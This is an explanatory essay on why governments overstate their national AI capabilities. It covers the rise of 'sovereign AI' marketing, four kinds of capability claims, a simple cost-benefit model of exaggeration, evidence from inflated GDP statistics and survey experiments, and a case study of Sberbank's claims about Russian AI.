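# Why Governments Overstate Their National AI Capabilities

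## What governments claim about their AI, and when a claim is overstated

Capability claims are public statements by or for a government about what its country's AI can do, who built it, how much hardware supports it, or where the country ranks. Governments make them often, such as when a president presents a national language model, or a ministry announces a data centre and compares it with the largest in the world. Many of these claims are accurate, but some go further than the evidence behind them. To tell which, a reader needs to know a little about how AI models are made and what "sovereign" has come to mean in this field.

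### Models, weights, benchmarks and compute

Most of the national models that governments present are foundation models, meaning large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Chatbots run on them. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. The weights start out random. As the model predicts what comes next in enormous quantities of text, the training software compares its predictions with the actual text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, so whoever has them has the model. Some developers publish their weights, creating open-weight models that anyone can download, inspect or build on.

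Training a leading AI model from scratch, which means starting from random weights instead of another developer's model, takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model to adapt it, costs far less. A team can download a foreign open-weight model, fine-tune it on local newspapers and court records, and have a respectable model in the national language without paying for the first stage of training. This is legitimate, but it is a different achievement from training a model from scratch. The difference matters for national claims because someone using the finished product may not be able to tell which method the team used.

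Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. By late 2025 the leading models all scored above 90% on one popular set of undergraduate-level exam questions, so a high score there no longer distinguishes a world-class model from a decent one. Scores can also mislead when a model has already seen the test questions in its training data, a problem called contamination.

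The remaining ingredient is compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI. Officials usually report it as a number of chips or as megawatts of electrical power. Most of the chips come from the American company Nvidia. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) put Nvidia's share of the world market at around 80%.

### Sovereign AI and national champions

"Sovereign AI" refers to AI models, data or computing hardware that a state says it controls. According to Dale, the idea gained prominence around 2020, in European debates about data protection and digital sovereignty. It became a slogan for heads of government only after Nvidia took it up.

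In November 2023 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) dates the term's global spread from this remark. That month Nvidia also told its shareholders that national investment in compute was "a new economic imperative", mentioned its work with India's government and the French cloud provider Scaleway, and put the market in the billions of dollars (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*). Three months later, on stage in Dubai with Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, Huang said that "every country needs to own the production of their own intelligence" (Caulfield, *NVIDIA CEO*, on the company's blog). He advised leaders of developing countries to start by putting their language and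 culture into their own large language model, which he said was "not that costly" and "also not that hard".

Nvidia later published a formal definition. Lee's post for the company, *What Is Sovereign AI?*, defines the term as a country's capacity to make AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". *The sovereignty trap* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, dates the post to 28 February 2024.

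Governments quickly adopted the phrase. Sherwood News' *Why countries are seeking to build sovereign AI* describes Denmark's king switching on a supercomputer with 1,528 Nvidia chips while Huang stood beside him. According to Chatham House, the London think tank, South Korea announced $75 billion for sovereign AI in June 2025. Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million in funding. By June 2026, Meinhardt and her co-authors had listed 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories", its name for data centres designed for AI.

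Nvidia sells the chips and had an obvious interest in all this, but it was not responsible for the whole movement. Chatham House points to worries that did not come from Huang's speeches, including concern about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law under which authorities can compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Huang gave governments with such worries a name for what they wanted and offered them chips to buy.

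Nvidia has since used the word "sovereign" less often. By August 2026 it had changed the headline of its blog post about Dubai from "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI" to "Every Country Needs AI", and had replaced "sovereign AI" in the text with "AI adapted for each country". Nvidia's *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities*, from July 2026, makes the same pitch without the word. *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments* (Tarre, 2026) nonetheless treated it as part of the sovereign AI market. Trade coverage still uses the label, and in September *Nvidia and Palantir are selling a sovereign AI stack* (Stanciuc, 2026) applied it to a supply-chain product. Nvidia's slogan in December was "own your own intelligence" (Martindale, 2026, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*), which is close to what Huang had said in Dubai.

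It is much less clear what the word "sovereign" commits a government to. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), separates "harder" definitions, which require every component to be domestic, from "softer" ones, which require the state to keep some strategic control over what it buys from abroad. Hardly any country could meet the harder standard. Even Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwanese factories that depend on Dutch machines, and Dale concludes that on a strict reading China is arguably the only sovereign AI nation. Meinhardt and her co-authors looked at what companies sell as sovereign AI and found that most of it is built on foreign technology.

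A minister can call a system sovereign and be right in the soft sense, while much of the audience takes the word in the hard sense. The Stanford researchers observe that this vagueness, inherited from older arguments over internet and data sovereignty, has helped governments gather broad support for very different policies. It also makes a claim of sovereignty difficult to refute, since the speaker can retreat to the soft sense.

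A second term, national champion, refers to a company or institute that a government backs and presents as representing the country. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays on AI industrial policy, gives DeepMind as a British example of a lost champion. Google acquired the London laboratory without the government blocking the sale, and prominent figures in British technology have since criticized the state for giving away a real champion. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI safety taskforce, even asked whether Britain should buy it back. People easily mistake a champion's achievements for the country's own, and they can do the same with its exaggerations.

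### Four kinds of claim, and who makes them

Capability claims fall into four kinds, and each calls for different evidence.

Performance claims are about how well a model does its work. In mid-2023, Falcon-40B, from Abu Dhabi's state-backed Technology Innovation Institute, displaced a model by the American company Meta at the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark scores for open models. Anyone could check that Falcon led the table at that time, but a claim that the Emirates had the best AI model in the world would have been overstated, because the table did not include the strongest closed models.

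Rank claims compare whole countries. Chatham House reproduces the 2024 ranks from the Global AI Index, compiled by the British news company Tortoise, which scores 83 countries on implementation, innovation and investment. The United States comes first and China second, followed by Singapore, Britain, France and South Korea; the United Arab Emirates is 20th. The order depends on how the compilers weight these measures, and Singapore's third place does not mean it has the third-best models. A minister who quotes a rank without naming the index does not tell listeners what the rank measures.

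Claims of origin concern who built a model and from what. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI models, described in a phrase quoted by Chatham House as "built by Indonesians for Indonesians", come from a partnership that includes Nvidia. Nvidia describes India's Sarvam platform as "built entirely on domestic infrastructure" and, in the same sentence, as powered by Nvidia chips. Both descriptions can be true if "infrastructure" means data centres on Indian soil, but the first would mislead a reader who took it to include the equipment inside them.

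The fourth kind of claim concerns hardware and investment, measured in chips, megawatts or money. The most common problem with these claims is that they present planned capacity as if it already existed. In July 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced that Japan's government, industrial leaders and the company itself were launching "the World's First National AI Infrastructure", but the text beneath the headline described 27,500 processors and 140 megawatts that the partners had yet to install. "World's first" is also a claim about rank, and whether it is true depends heavily on what counts as national infrastructure, since Denmark's machine was already running.

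Leaders and ministers make the most visible claims about national AI, in speeches and at launches. Agencies put figures into strategies and progress reports, where they look more like data and tend to last longer. State-backed firms and institutes often make a claim first because they have the technical details, and officials then repeat their wording.

A company's claim most clearly becomes the government's when a minister repeats it, whatever the source. Endorsement is nearly as clear, as when a ministry puts the claim on its own website or a leader appears at the launch under a banner that carries it. Funding is a weaker link, because a ministry that pays for part of a data centre has not vouched for everything the builder says about itself. Public money should therefore tie a government only to claims about the project it funds. By that rule, the Japanese announcement counts as a government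 claim, even though an American company issued it, because the headline includes the government and the economy ministry supports the project. A boast that a start-up with no state money makes on its own does not count.

### What makes a claim an overstatement

An overstatement is a capability claim stronger than the evidence available at the time, whether or not the speaker knew it.

A claim is overstated when the speaker asserts more than the evidence supports. For example, a model's good scores on English medical questions do not show that it can advise a nurse who writes in Hausa.

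Whether a claim is overstated depends on the evidence available when it was made. A minister who declares in January, with no test results, that the national model equals the world's best has made an overstated claim, even if tests in June show that the minister was right. A claim based on careful testing that later research overturned was mistaken but not overstated. Evidence also includes what a government or its partners hold in private. If secret results support a public claim, outsiders cannot confirm it but would be wrong to call it an overstatement. Since outsiders rarely know what private evidence exists, the fair verdict on many claims is "unsupported so far".

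The phrase "whether or not the speaker knew it" leaves out the speaker's state of mind. This groups careless officials with dishonest ones, but records can be used to check a claim and rarely a motive, and people who rely on an inflated claim are misled whatever the motive.

Several neighbouring kinds of statement are easy to confuse with overstatement. The examples in the table are invented.

| Statement | Example | How it relates to overstatement |
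|---|---|---|
| Target | "We will have 50,000 AI chips by 2030." | States an intention, not a present capability |
| Forecast | "Our models will catch up within three years." | Predicts; one judges it by its reasoning and later by the outcome |
| Lie | "Our model came first", from a minister who has read that it came ninth | The speaker knows the claim is false; an overstatement needs no such knowledge |
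| Honest mistake | "We trained it from scratch", from a minister who misread a briefing | Innocent, but still an overstatement if the evidence to hand showed otherwise |
| Deterrent bluff | "Our AI can switch off your power grid", to a hostile neighbour | The speaker knowingly exaggerates so that a foreign government holds back |
| Threat inflation | "Their AI is years ahead of ours." | Exaggerates a rival's strength, usually to win support or money at home |

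Targets cause the most trouble in practice. The European Union aims to supply 20% of the world's chips by 2030, and Dale reports that the EU's own court of auditors found the strategy "deeply disconnected from reality". But an unrealistic target is not an overstated capability. An official would be overstating if they described Europe as already making a fifth of the world's chips, and that shift from target to present capability can happen within a single press release.

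A claim about one country's rank in AI is also a claim about its rivals. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, put China 18 to 24 months behind the United States, a 2025 estimate that Dale cites. If the estimate was too high, it overstated the American lead, and if it was too low, it inflated the Chinese threat. An official can do either, depending on whether they want to project confidence or win a bigger budget.

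A change in vocabulary can also make a country's AI sound more capable than it is, even if nobody makes a specific factual claim. In September 2026 Trump proposed at the UN General Assembly to rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", and then ordered federal agencies to adopt the term. Huang was soon calling data centres "superintelligence factories" (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls data centers 'superintelligence factories'*, 2026). In Silicon Valley, as InternetUA's *Nvidia називає ШІ «суперінтелектом» на вимогу Білого дому* (2026) points out, the word usually means a hypothetical AI far beyond human intelligence. Renaming the field is not by itself a claim about what American systems can do. But an official who uses the new term to say that the country "leads the world in superintelligence" may mean only that it leads in AI, while a foreign listener who has not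 heard about the renaming will take it as a far bigger claim.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a company tells a ministry that its model scored 88% on a mathematics benchmark, and the minister believes the figure and repeats it on television, but the company's own logs record 71%. This is still an overstatement by the government, because the contrary evidence existed and the minister made the claim on the government's behalf. If the company knew the real score, it also lied. Suppose instead that the model did score 88%, but nobody checked whether the test questions were in its training data, and they were. The minister could accurately say that the model scored 88% on this test, but saying that it can solve 88% of problems like these would be an overstatement, because such contamination is a well-known hazard and an unchecked score is not enough evidence for that claim.

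In the second case, the score is accurate and uncontaminated, but the test is easy. A ministry announces that the national model scored 92% on an old exam benchmark and "matches the best in the world". The comparison is an overstatement because every strong model scores about that much on such a test, so the result cannot show which is better. The case is harder to judge if the ministry publishes only the 92%, under a photograph of the launch, and leaves the public to conclude that the model matches the best. The announcement then states nothing stronger than the evidence. One could reasonably object that the ministry knew how people would read it, and the definition does not fully settle the matter. It is safer to judge what officials actually said, even if some cleverly worded announcements then don't count as overstatements.

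In the last case, a government says in 2025 that a 100-megawatt data centre will open in 2027, but in 2027 the building is only half finished. The delay alone doesn't show that the forecast was overstated, since large construction projects run late everywhere. But if the government also said in 2025 that it had secured the land, power connection and money when it had secured only the land, it overstated its progress, and this would be true even if the centre had opened on time. If in 2027 the minister still counts the unfinished site's 100 megawatts in the country's current capacity, that is another overstatement.

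## What overstating AI capability gains a government at home

When a minister says that the national model matches the world's best, the audience includes voters, the leader who appointed the minister, the finance ministry, investors in the company that built the model, scientists who might work there, and firms that hope to sell the next batch of chips. These groups want different things from the claim, and some can check it far more easily than others.

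### Who rewards a strong claim

Claims about a country's AI rank may appeal to voters through national pride. The political scientist Steven Ward used cross-national and American data and two survey experiments to show that people feel prouder of their country when its international status is higher. Other scholars argue that the public hardly responds to changes in a country's position in the world. A claim about AI rank is a claim about status, and someone who has never heard of a foundation model can understand "third in the world".

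A national chatbot also gives a minister something to unveil. Boston Consulting Group, whose report TechRadar's *Countries building national LLMs for 'AI sovereignty' are 'doomed,' analyst says* summarises, called giant models the most visible part of AI and the least realistic place for many countries to compete. It preferred a South Korean scheme that helps small and mid-sized firms pay for AI tools, in some versions with as much as $140,000 each. Broader Korean voucher programmes have reached 127,000 businesses. That may do more for the economy than a national model would, but it makes a poor launch event. (Boston Consulting Group sells advice to governments, so it has its own interest in what they choose.)

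Rulers are also an audience for claims about AI, and in some countries the most important one. In November 2025, Vladimir Putin spoke at the annual AI conference of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which the state controls and which builds the GigaChat language model. Before his speech, he toured an exhibition with Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, and the digital development minister. Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* reports that he saw Sberbank's humanoid robot, its GigaChat assistants and a model from the technology company Yandex. According to *Russia Cannot Be Dependent on Foreign AI Networks* (2025), a summary of the speech, he said that Sberbank's and Yandex's products were among the best in the world. DZRH's *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, a news report on the same speech, noted that Russia lags behind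 the United States and China. It is unclear what persuaded Putin, but some of the people showing him the products had built them and wanted the state's support.

A leader whose officials inflate their reports can overstate AI capability in good faith. Martinez (2017), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, cites research showing that Chinese provincial officials exaggerate the growth they report to Beijing, and that public employees in some developing countries mislead their own governments about the services they run. Honest reporting can also be dangerous for officials. Martinez gives the extreme example of the 1937 Soviet census, after which the regime executed the civil servants in charge because it disliked the results.

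Agencies that want money must convince a finance ministry that a modest sum can make a difference. ICTworks, a site about technology in development, compares India's $1.25 billion AI programme with the $690 billion in capital spending projected for the four largest American cloud companies in 2026, more than 500 times as much. An official who says the money will buy a useful model some way below the best invites the question of why the state should not rent a foreign one. Promising a place among the leaders avoids that question. Once the programme is running, reports of success protect next year's budget.

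Some governments also have a financial or political stake in particular companies. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) describes how the French and German governments supported the 2023 financing rounds of the language-model start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and how Canada's government led a round for Cohere, a Canadian one. Ministerial praise can help such a company raise its next round at a higher valuation, which makes the state's earlier support look wise. Praise alone rarely secures the money, because investors examine products first. But a minister who tells a summit that the company leads Europe usually risks nothing comparable to the penalties a founder can face under securities law for misleading investors about test scores.

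Scientists deciding whether to emigrate are harder to impress. Haifeng Huang's *From "the Moon Is Rounder Abroad" to "Bravo, My Country"* (2021) describes how admiration for foreign prosperity, widespread in China for a long time after the country opened up in the late 1970s, contributed to dissatisfaction with the government and a large exodus of students and emigrants. A government that is losing its engineers has good reason to tell them that exciting work is happening at home. Chavez finds similar thinking behind Singapore's $52 million SEA-LION project, which builds models for Southeast Asian languages, because such projects appeal to researchers and show investors that the country is serious about AI. But a machine-learning researcher choosing between Singapore and San Francisco can read the technical reports, ask friends how many chips a laboratory has and compare salaries, so exaggeration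 achieves little with this audience unless it also brings in real chips.

Vendors profit whether or not a government's claims about its AI are true, because chip sellers are paid when the machines arrive. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has repeated his sovereign AI pitch in Thailand, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and several European countries, and ICTworks calls sovereign AI a sales channel in which governments buy with public money. Nigeria's AI strategy lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as stakeholders in formulating it. Kenya's government names several of the same companies as investors, and concedes in its policy that reliance on outside funding may limit the country's autonomy. If the national model turns out to be mediocre, the minister has to explain why, and may well say that the country needs more chips.

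### When exaggerating pays

A simple calculation connects these audiences. Let B be the immediate gain to the speaker from making an exaggerated claim instead of an accurate one, added up over everyone who rewards it. Let p be the probability that someone exposes the exaggeration while the speaker is still in office, and let K be the cost to the speaker if that happens. Exaggerating pays when

B > p × K.

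As an invented example, suppose a claim brings the speaker a benefit B of 10 and risks a loss K of 20 with probability p, in arbitrary units of political benefit. If p is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6, and the speaker gains 4 on average. If p is 0.6, the expected loss is 12, and the speaker loses 2 on average. The break-even point is p = B/K, which here is 0.5.

An exaggerated claim is exposed only if the evidence arrives before the speaker leaves office, someone tests the claim against it, and the public hears the result. Suppose the probabilities of these steps, each given the ones before it, are 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5. The probability of exposure, p, is their product, 0.3, which is low enough that the speaker gains from exaggerating. If a free press and a determined opposition ensure that the public always hears the result, the last probability rises to 1 and p rises to 0.6, so the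 speaker no longer gains from exaggerating.

Overstatement should be more common where claims are checked late. A minister who expects to serve for two years risks little by boasting about a data centre due in four. It should also be more common where the audience cannot test the claim. Anyone can download an open-weight model and try it, but only civil servants can try a closed model that the state keeps for its own offices. A weak opposition, a weak press or a programme that escapes ordinary scrutiny should have the same effect. Wang (2025) argues in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* that once national elites agree that sovereign AI is urgent, the work often goes ahead outside normal institutional routines. If so, overstatement is less likely to be exposed in the projects that governments boast about most.

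Speakers can also lower the risk of being proved wrong by making vaguer claims. "Among the best in the world" is nearly impossible to refute, whereas "first on this benchmark" can become false within hours. The vaguer phrase is much safer and probably earns only a little less applause.

Overstating capability can still benefit a government when audiences know that governments exaggerate and discount what they hear, so B does not shrink to nothing. Martinez, drawing on a model of media control by Gehlbach and colleagues, explains that listeners can still learn something from good news as long as some governments admit to bad news. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 countries have a strong national model and all of them say so, while half of the 60 with a weak model make the same claim. A listener who hears the claim should put the chance that it is true at 40 out of 70, or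 about 57%, up from 40% before hearing it. If all 60 claimed strength, the listener would learn nothing from the claim. Exaggeration therefore depends on other governments being honest, and becomes less useful as fewer of them are.

The formula assumes a speaker who calculates, and many speakers simply believe what they say. But where leaders promote optimistic officials and sideline the rest, the optimists make the announcements, and the pattern of claims looks much as it would if every speaker had calculated.

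### Exaggeration in growth figures

The best evidence for these predictions comes from economic statistics. Governments everywhere gain from reporting high growth, and most of them control the agency that calculates it. As an independent measure, Martinez used satellite data on night-time light, which rises with economic activity and can hardly be faked by governments.

The method compares how reported gross domestic product (GDP) moves with light in different kinds of regime. In simplified form, Martinez estimated

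ln(GDP) = b × ln(lights) + c × autocracy + d × (ln(lights) × autocracy),

with a separate constant for each country and each year. The coefficient b is the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light rises by 1%. If d is zero, extra light goes with the same extra GDP everywhere. If d is positive, an autocracy reports more growth than a democracy does for the same increase in light. Martinez found that d is positive, and interprets the difference as exaggeration.

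*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, using data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The Becker Friedman Institute's piece of the same title gives the example of a true growth rate of 2% appearing as 2.7%. An earlier draft of the paper, which covered 179 countries up to 2008, estimated that growth was inflated by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. The correction changes which countries look successful. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* (2022) that democracies made up five of the 20 fastest-growing economies on the official figures and ten after adjustment.

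Martinez also examined when and where the gap widens, and the results match the model closely. In the draft, the gap is larger in the year before an election and in years of low growth, when good news is worth more and B is higher. It is also larger in countries without an elected legislature or a constitutional court, where p is lower. Martinez found the gap in investment and government spending, where statisticians rely on the government's own numbers, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners also record, or in private consumption, which household surveys can check.

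This evidence does not directly show officials changing figures. Reported growth might outpace light in autocracies for an innocent reason, such as a shift towards industries that use little light. Martinez tested several such explanations, including the mix of industries, urbanisation, access to electricity and the quality of statistical agencies, and none accounted for the gap. It is even harder to find an innocent explanation for why the gap grows and shrinks with political incentives. Martinez also found no gap among countries that subscribe to an International Monetary Fund standard for publishing statistics. Subscribing may therefore be a remedy, but this is less certain because countries choose whether to subscribe, and those that report honestly have less to fear from doing so.

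The result about the parts of GDP is the most useful one for AI. An open-weight model is like an export because people abroad can check it. A planned data centre, or a closed model for civil servants, is like government investment because only the state has the records, so we would expect more exaggeration about projects of this kind.

The 35% figure for growth does not carry over to AI. Growth has a standard unit, and satellites measure light the same way over every country, but there is no comparable measure of a nation's AI capability. Statistical offices also publish growth figures on a schedule, in bad years as well as good ones, while governments announce AI achievements when they choose to and can mislead by keeping quiet about failures. Many AI claims also begin with companies seeking investment, and democracies have many of these companies. The gap in overstatement between autocracies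 and democracies might be much smaller for AI than for growth, or might not exist.

### What happens when people learn the truth

The growth figures are little help in estimating how much a government gains from an inflated national image, or how much it loses when people find out. Haifeng Huang's survey experiments in China come close to measuring both, but they concern the country's popularity abroad, not its technology.

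In spring 2021 Huang asked 2,545 people in China to guess the results of six real opinion polls. One question was about the median share of people in 14 advanced economies who viewed China positively. The Pew Research Center's figure was 24%. Respondents overestimated China's popularity by an average of 34.4 percentage points per question, and 96.6% of them overestimated more often than they underestimated.

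Huang then told a randomly chosen half of the respondents the correct answers and asked everyone what they thought of the country. Those given the answers rated China's situation, prospects, political system and government about 5 percentage points lower than the others, and their expectations for its success abroad were 6.4 points lower. When Huang surveyed participants again two to four weeks later, the differences were still 4.9 and 5.9 points. The corrected group still overestimated China's popularity, but by 12.9 points per question instead of 34.5. The corrections worked about as well on people who had overestimated on all six questions as on the rest.

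In a third study, in 2025, Huang gave a similar test to 559 Chinese students at Ohio State University. On the questions in both studies, the students overestimated less than people in China had. Learning the true figures still made them less nationalistic and less likely to say that China was on the right track.

This evidence suggests that an inflated view of the nation's standing raises goodwill toward the government by several points, and that a few accurate numbers from a credible pollster can remove that gain. The effect is moderate by the standards of political persuasion. Views on policy barely changed, apart from a small drop in support for aggressive diplomacy.

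Two features of the experiments make it hard to use these figures as estimates of B and K. Respondents learned that they had been wrong, but not that anyone had lied to them, and a government might lose much more than 5 points if people discovered a deliberate deception. But Huang also put the corrections directly in front of respondents, while citizens with a censored press might never see them, which keeps p low whatever K is. Huang also describes a longer-term problem that the simple model leaves out. Citizens who expect too much of their country will be disappointed when better information reaches them, so a government that has raised expectations may have to keep manipulating information to protect those expectations.

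Huang thinks the results probably extend to beliefs about hard power, such as military strength, but did not test this. AI may fall somewhere between popularity and hard power. A league table can correct a false belief about rank as well as a Pew poll corrected beliefs about popularity. But citizens who use the national chatbot every day also have personal experience to go on, which could lead them to doubt an official claim or, if the chatbot is pleasant enough, to keep believing it.

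### Do voters reward claims about AI?

Evidence about AI itself is thinner and mixed. The most direct support for AI pride comes from Cheng (2026), in research presented at the University of Hong Kong. Cheng analysed social media posts about a domestic hardware maker hit by sanctions and about two popular AI agents, one foreign and one domestic. Users discussed the domestic agent in terms of breakthroughs and national pride, while resentment over the sanctions carried over into their opinions of the foreign agent. In a preregistered survey experiment, messages about threats to national technology made people feel less positive about the foreign system. Feelings about a product do not necessarily become approval of a government, which has to persuade people that it deserves the credit.

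Kiss (2025) found that people in less democratic countries accept AI more readily and trust it more. Differences in population and in knowledge of AI explain only part of this, and the result holds with democracy scores from before the AI boom. People under authoritarian governments may therefore be more receptive to good news about AI. They may also trust AI because their governments keep praising it.

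Voters seem much less enthusiastic about AI in the democracies that researchers have studied most. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that most knew little about AI and many were pessimistic about its effect on jobs. In the United States, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that concern about AI is growing rapidly and that most Americans would vote for or against a candidate depending on that candidate's position on it. The institute campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws, so its poll calls for some caution, although the general unease matches what Boffa and colleagues found.

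Americans also doubt the usual claim of AI leadership. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, in which only 15% were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in ten years.

A politician who tells such voters that the nation leads the world in AI may mostly remind them of something that worries them. Their limited knowledge would make an inflated claim easier to get away with, but the politician may not gain much from it. In these countries, governments that overstate their AI capabilities probably gain more from investors, party leaders and budget committees than from the public. A direct test would show voters either an accurate or an inflated claim about national AI and then ask what they think of the government. The surveys above mostly cover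 other questions.

### Reasons to claim weakness, or to hide strength

Governments sometimes benefit from appearing weak. For example, poor countries can receive grants and cheap loans from the International Development Association, part of the World Bank, until their national income passes a threshold. Martinez found that, among countries that began below the threshold, autocracies tended to exaggerate their economic growth only after they had passed it and lost access to new aid. Until then, reporting a bigger economy could have cost them money.

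In AI, the equivalent is the warning that the country is falling behind. Canada's government has combined this warning with a boast. Chavez reports that it believes Canada has the talent and companies to lead the world in AI, but fears that a shortage of compute could let other countries lure them away. The government's confidence in its talent and companies is an argument for investing in Canada, and its fear of losing them is an argument for spending the money now, in this case about $1.5 billion for computing.

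European governments have used the same warning for more than raising money. According to Chavez, France and Germany gave Mistral and Aleph Alpha political support to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In late 2023, during the debate over the European Union's AI Act, the French, German and Italian governments argued that rules that held back innovation could badly damage a country's prospects in AI. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, later made the same argument. Companies that oppose regulation benefit when governments fear decline.

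An American agency can argue more easily for a bigger budget if a rival seems close behind or ahead, as the Soviet Union did during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. David Sacks's estimate that China lags far behind weakens that argument.

Wang's comparison of the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore suggests that fear of rivals increases state spending on AI. The more sharply a country's elites perceived competition over AI, the more the state invested in its capacity to develop it. But Wang measured perception largely through speeches and official documents, so the comparison cannot show whether leaders spent because they felt threatened or talked about threats to justify spending they already wanted. All four governments also increased their efforts, so the comparison includes no government that was worried but did nothing.

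Claiming weakness is also fairly safe. If a country turns out to be stronger than its officials feared, they can take credit for the improvement, and few voters will punish them for excessive caution. In the model, K is small, so even a modest gain can justify the claim.

Hiding strength from rivals is a different matter, because the capability is real. *Conceal or Reveal?* (winter 2019/20), by Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, examines military capabilities that work only if the enemy does not know about them. Revealing one gives an adversary the chance to counter it, but keeping it secret brings no political benefit, because the adversary does not know the real balance of power. Most earlier scholars concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long argue that long peacetime competition can make it worthwhile, depending partly on how unique the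 capability is. A country with several ways of doing the same thing loses less by revealing one of them.

Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, similarly treats revealing and concealing as tools a government can use together. The American examples include the B-2 bomber and the F-117 stealth aircraft. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, also debate the concern that the technology may spread to others.

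China has tried both approaches. Chavez notes that it has reportedly stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, to keep its progress secret. This fits the advice of former leader Deng Xiaoping, which China Media Project translates as "hide our strengths and bide our time". In September 2017, a scholar at the Communist Party's training school warned that it was too soon to treat China as a mature global power.

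Secrecy changes the model because a government that reveals a real capability helps its rivals counter it, while a government that invents one gives nothing away. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that claiming a secret capability brings a gain of 10 whether or not the claim is true. The truthful government loses 7 because its rivals adapt, so it keeps 3. The bluffing government faces the expected loss of 6 from the earlier example, so it keeps 4. Under these conditions, the weaker country has more reason to boast, and the boast is poor evidence that the secret AI exists.

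### What Sberbank tells buyers and what Russians hear

Several of these incentives are at work in one Russian institution, Sberbank. In June 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, the first deputy chairman of its management board, told Reuters that the bank was offering to build sovereign AI models for friendly countries. He said such a model would at first be slower than its rivals and "in some areas not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek", but would reflect traditional values. Kohanets's *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains—but Excels at "Traditional Values"* appeared in a Ukrainian outlet that had good reason to welcome this admission, but it quotes Vedyakhin's interview at length.

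He had made a similar claim in an earlier Reuters interview, which HackerNoon's *AI Is Like a Nuclear Project* summarises. He counted Russia among seven countries with home-grown AI and put it six to nine months behind the United States and China.

Modesty makes sense in front of this audience because Sberbank publishes an open version of GigaChat, which a foreign ministry can download and compare with DeepSeek before it signs anything. If exaggeration had a 0.9 chance of exposure, the speaker in the invented example would lose 8. Admitting that the model needs work also helped Vedyakhin sell the service of adapting it. He said buyers lacked the specialists to adapt the model and keep it from producing content their governments did not want, and that doing this for them was "a major IT project in itself".

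Russians have heard a more confident version. A few days before the interview, Putin told reporters that Russia was one of perhaps three countries developing sovereign AI, according to TASS's *Russia is one of three countries developing sovereign AI, Putin says*. Vedyakhin also sounded more confident at home. Kommersant's interview with him from Sberbank's conference that autumn is headlined *Россия по причине ограничений научилась делать суверенный ИИ* (2026), a quotation saying that restrictions had taught Russia to make sovereign AI. The headline presents the chip shortage as a source of national achievement.

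Russia's AI industry sometimes admits weakness at home as well as abroad, however. In September 2026 Gref told a domestic technology conference that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, and that he feared the gap would persist. He blamed a shortage of compute, according to Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*. BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026) reported that Yandex's director of AI development agreed with him that AI was hard to develop in Russia under current conditions.

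The following month Anton Frolov, a Sberbank vice-president, gave similar figures in an interview with the website of Russian state television (Feshchuk, 2026, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*). He put the gap at about six months with China and perhaps twelve with the best American models, said it was not fatal, and blamed American control of advanced chips.

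These admissions are easier to understand as requests. Sberbank needs chips that sanctions prevent it from buying, and Gref had discussed buying Chinese ones during Putin's visit to China in May. By measuring the gap in months and blaming it on hardware, Sberbank tells the Kremlin that the engineers are good and that money and diplomacy can solve the problem. Frolov made the flattering part of this argument explicit the same day. In a second interview by Feshchuk (2026), *В Сбербанке оценили влияние политики открытости при создании ИИ-моделей*, he said that building a foundation model was comparable to a nuclear or space programme and that only a handful of countries could afford it.

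Admitting that a country is behind can still overstate its capability. Gref said that all estimates put Russia about six months behind China, but the reports do not identify the estimates. If the true gap is two years, his figure makes Russia look more capable than it is while sounding candid.

Officials closer to Putin have responded to the gap by playing down the race. At the conference where Gref spoke, Maxim Oreshkin, the deputy head of the presidential administration, said that how a country used a model was becoming much more important than the model's size. In November Putin told Sberbank's conference that having the latest generation of AI did not guarantee technological superiority. RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) pointed out that he had once said a monopoly in AI would make its owner ruler of the world. According to Sputnik's *Russia Will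 Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread in All* (2026), he also warned in the November speech that lenders to the giant computing centres now under construction might not get their money back. He added that Russian researchers were among the most cited in the world.

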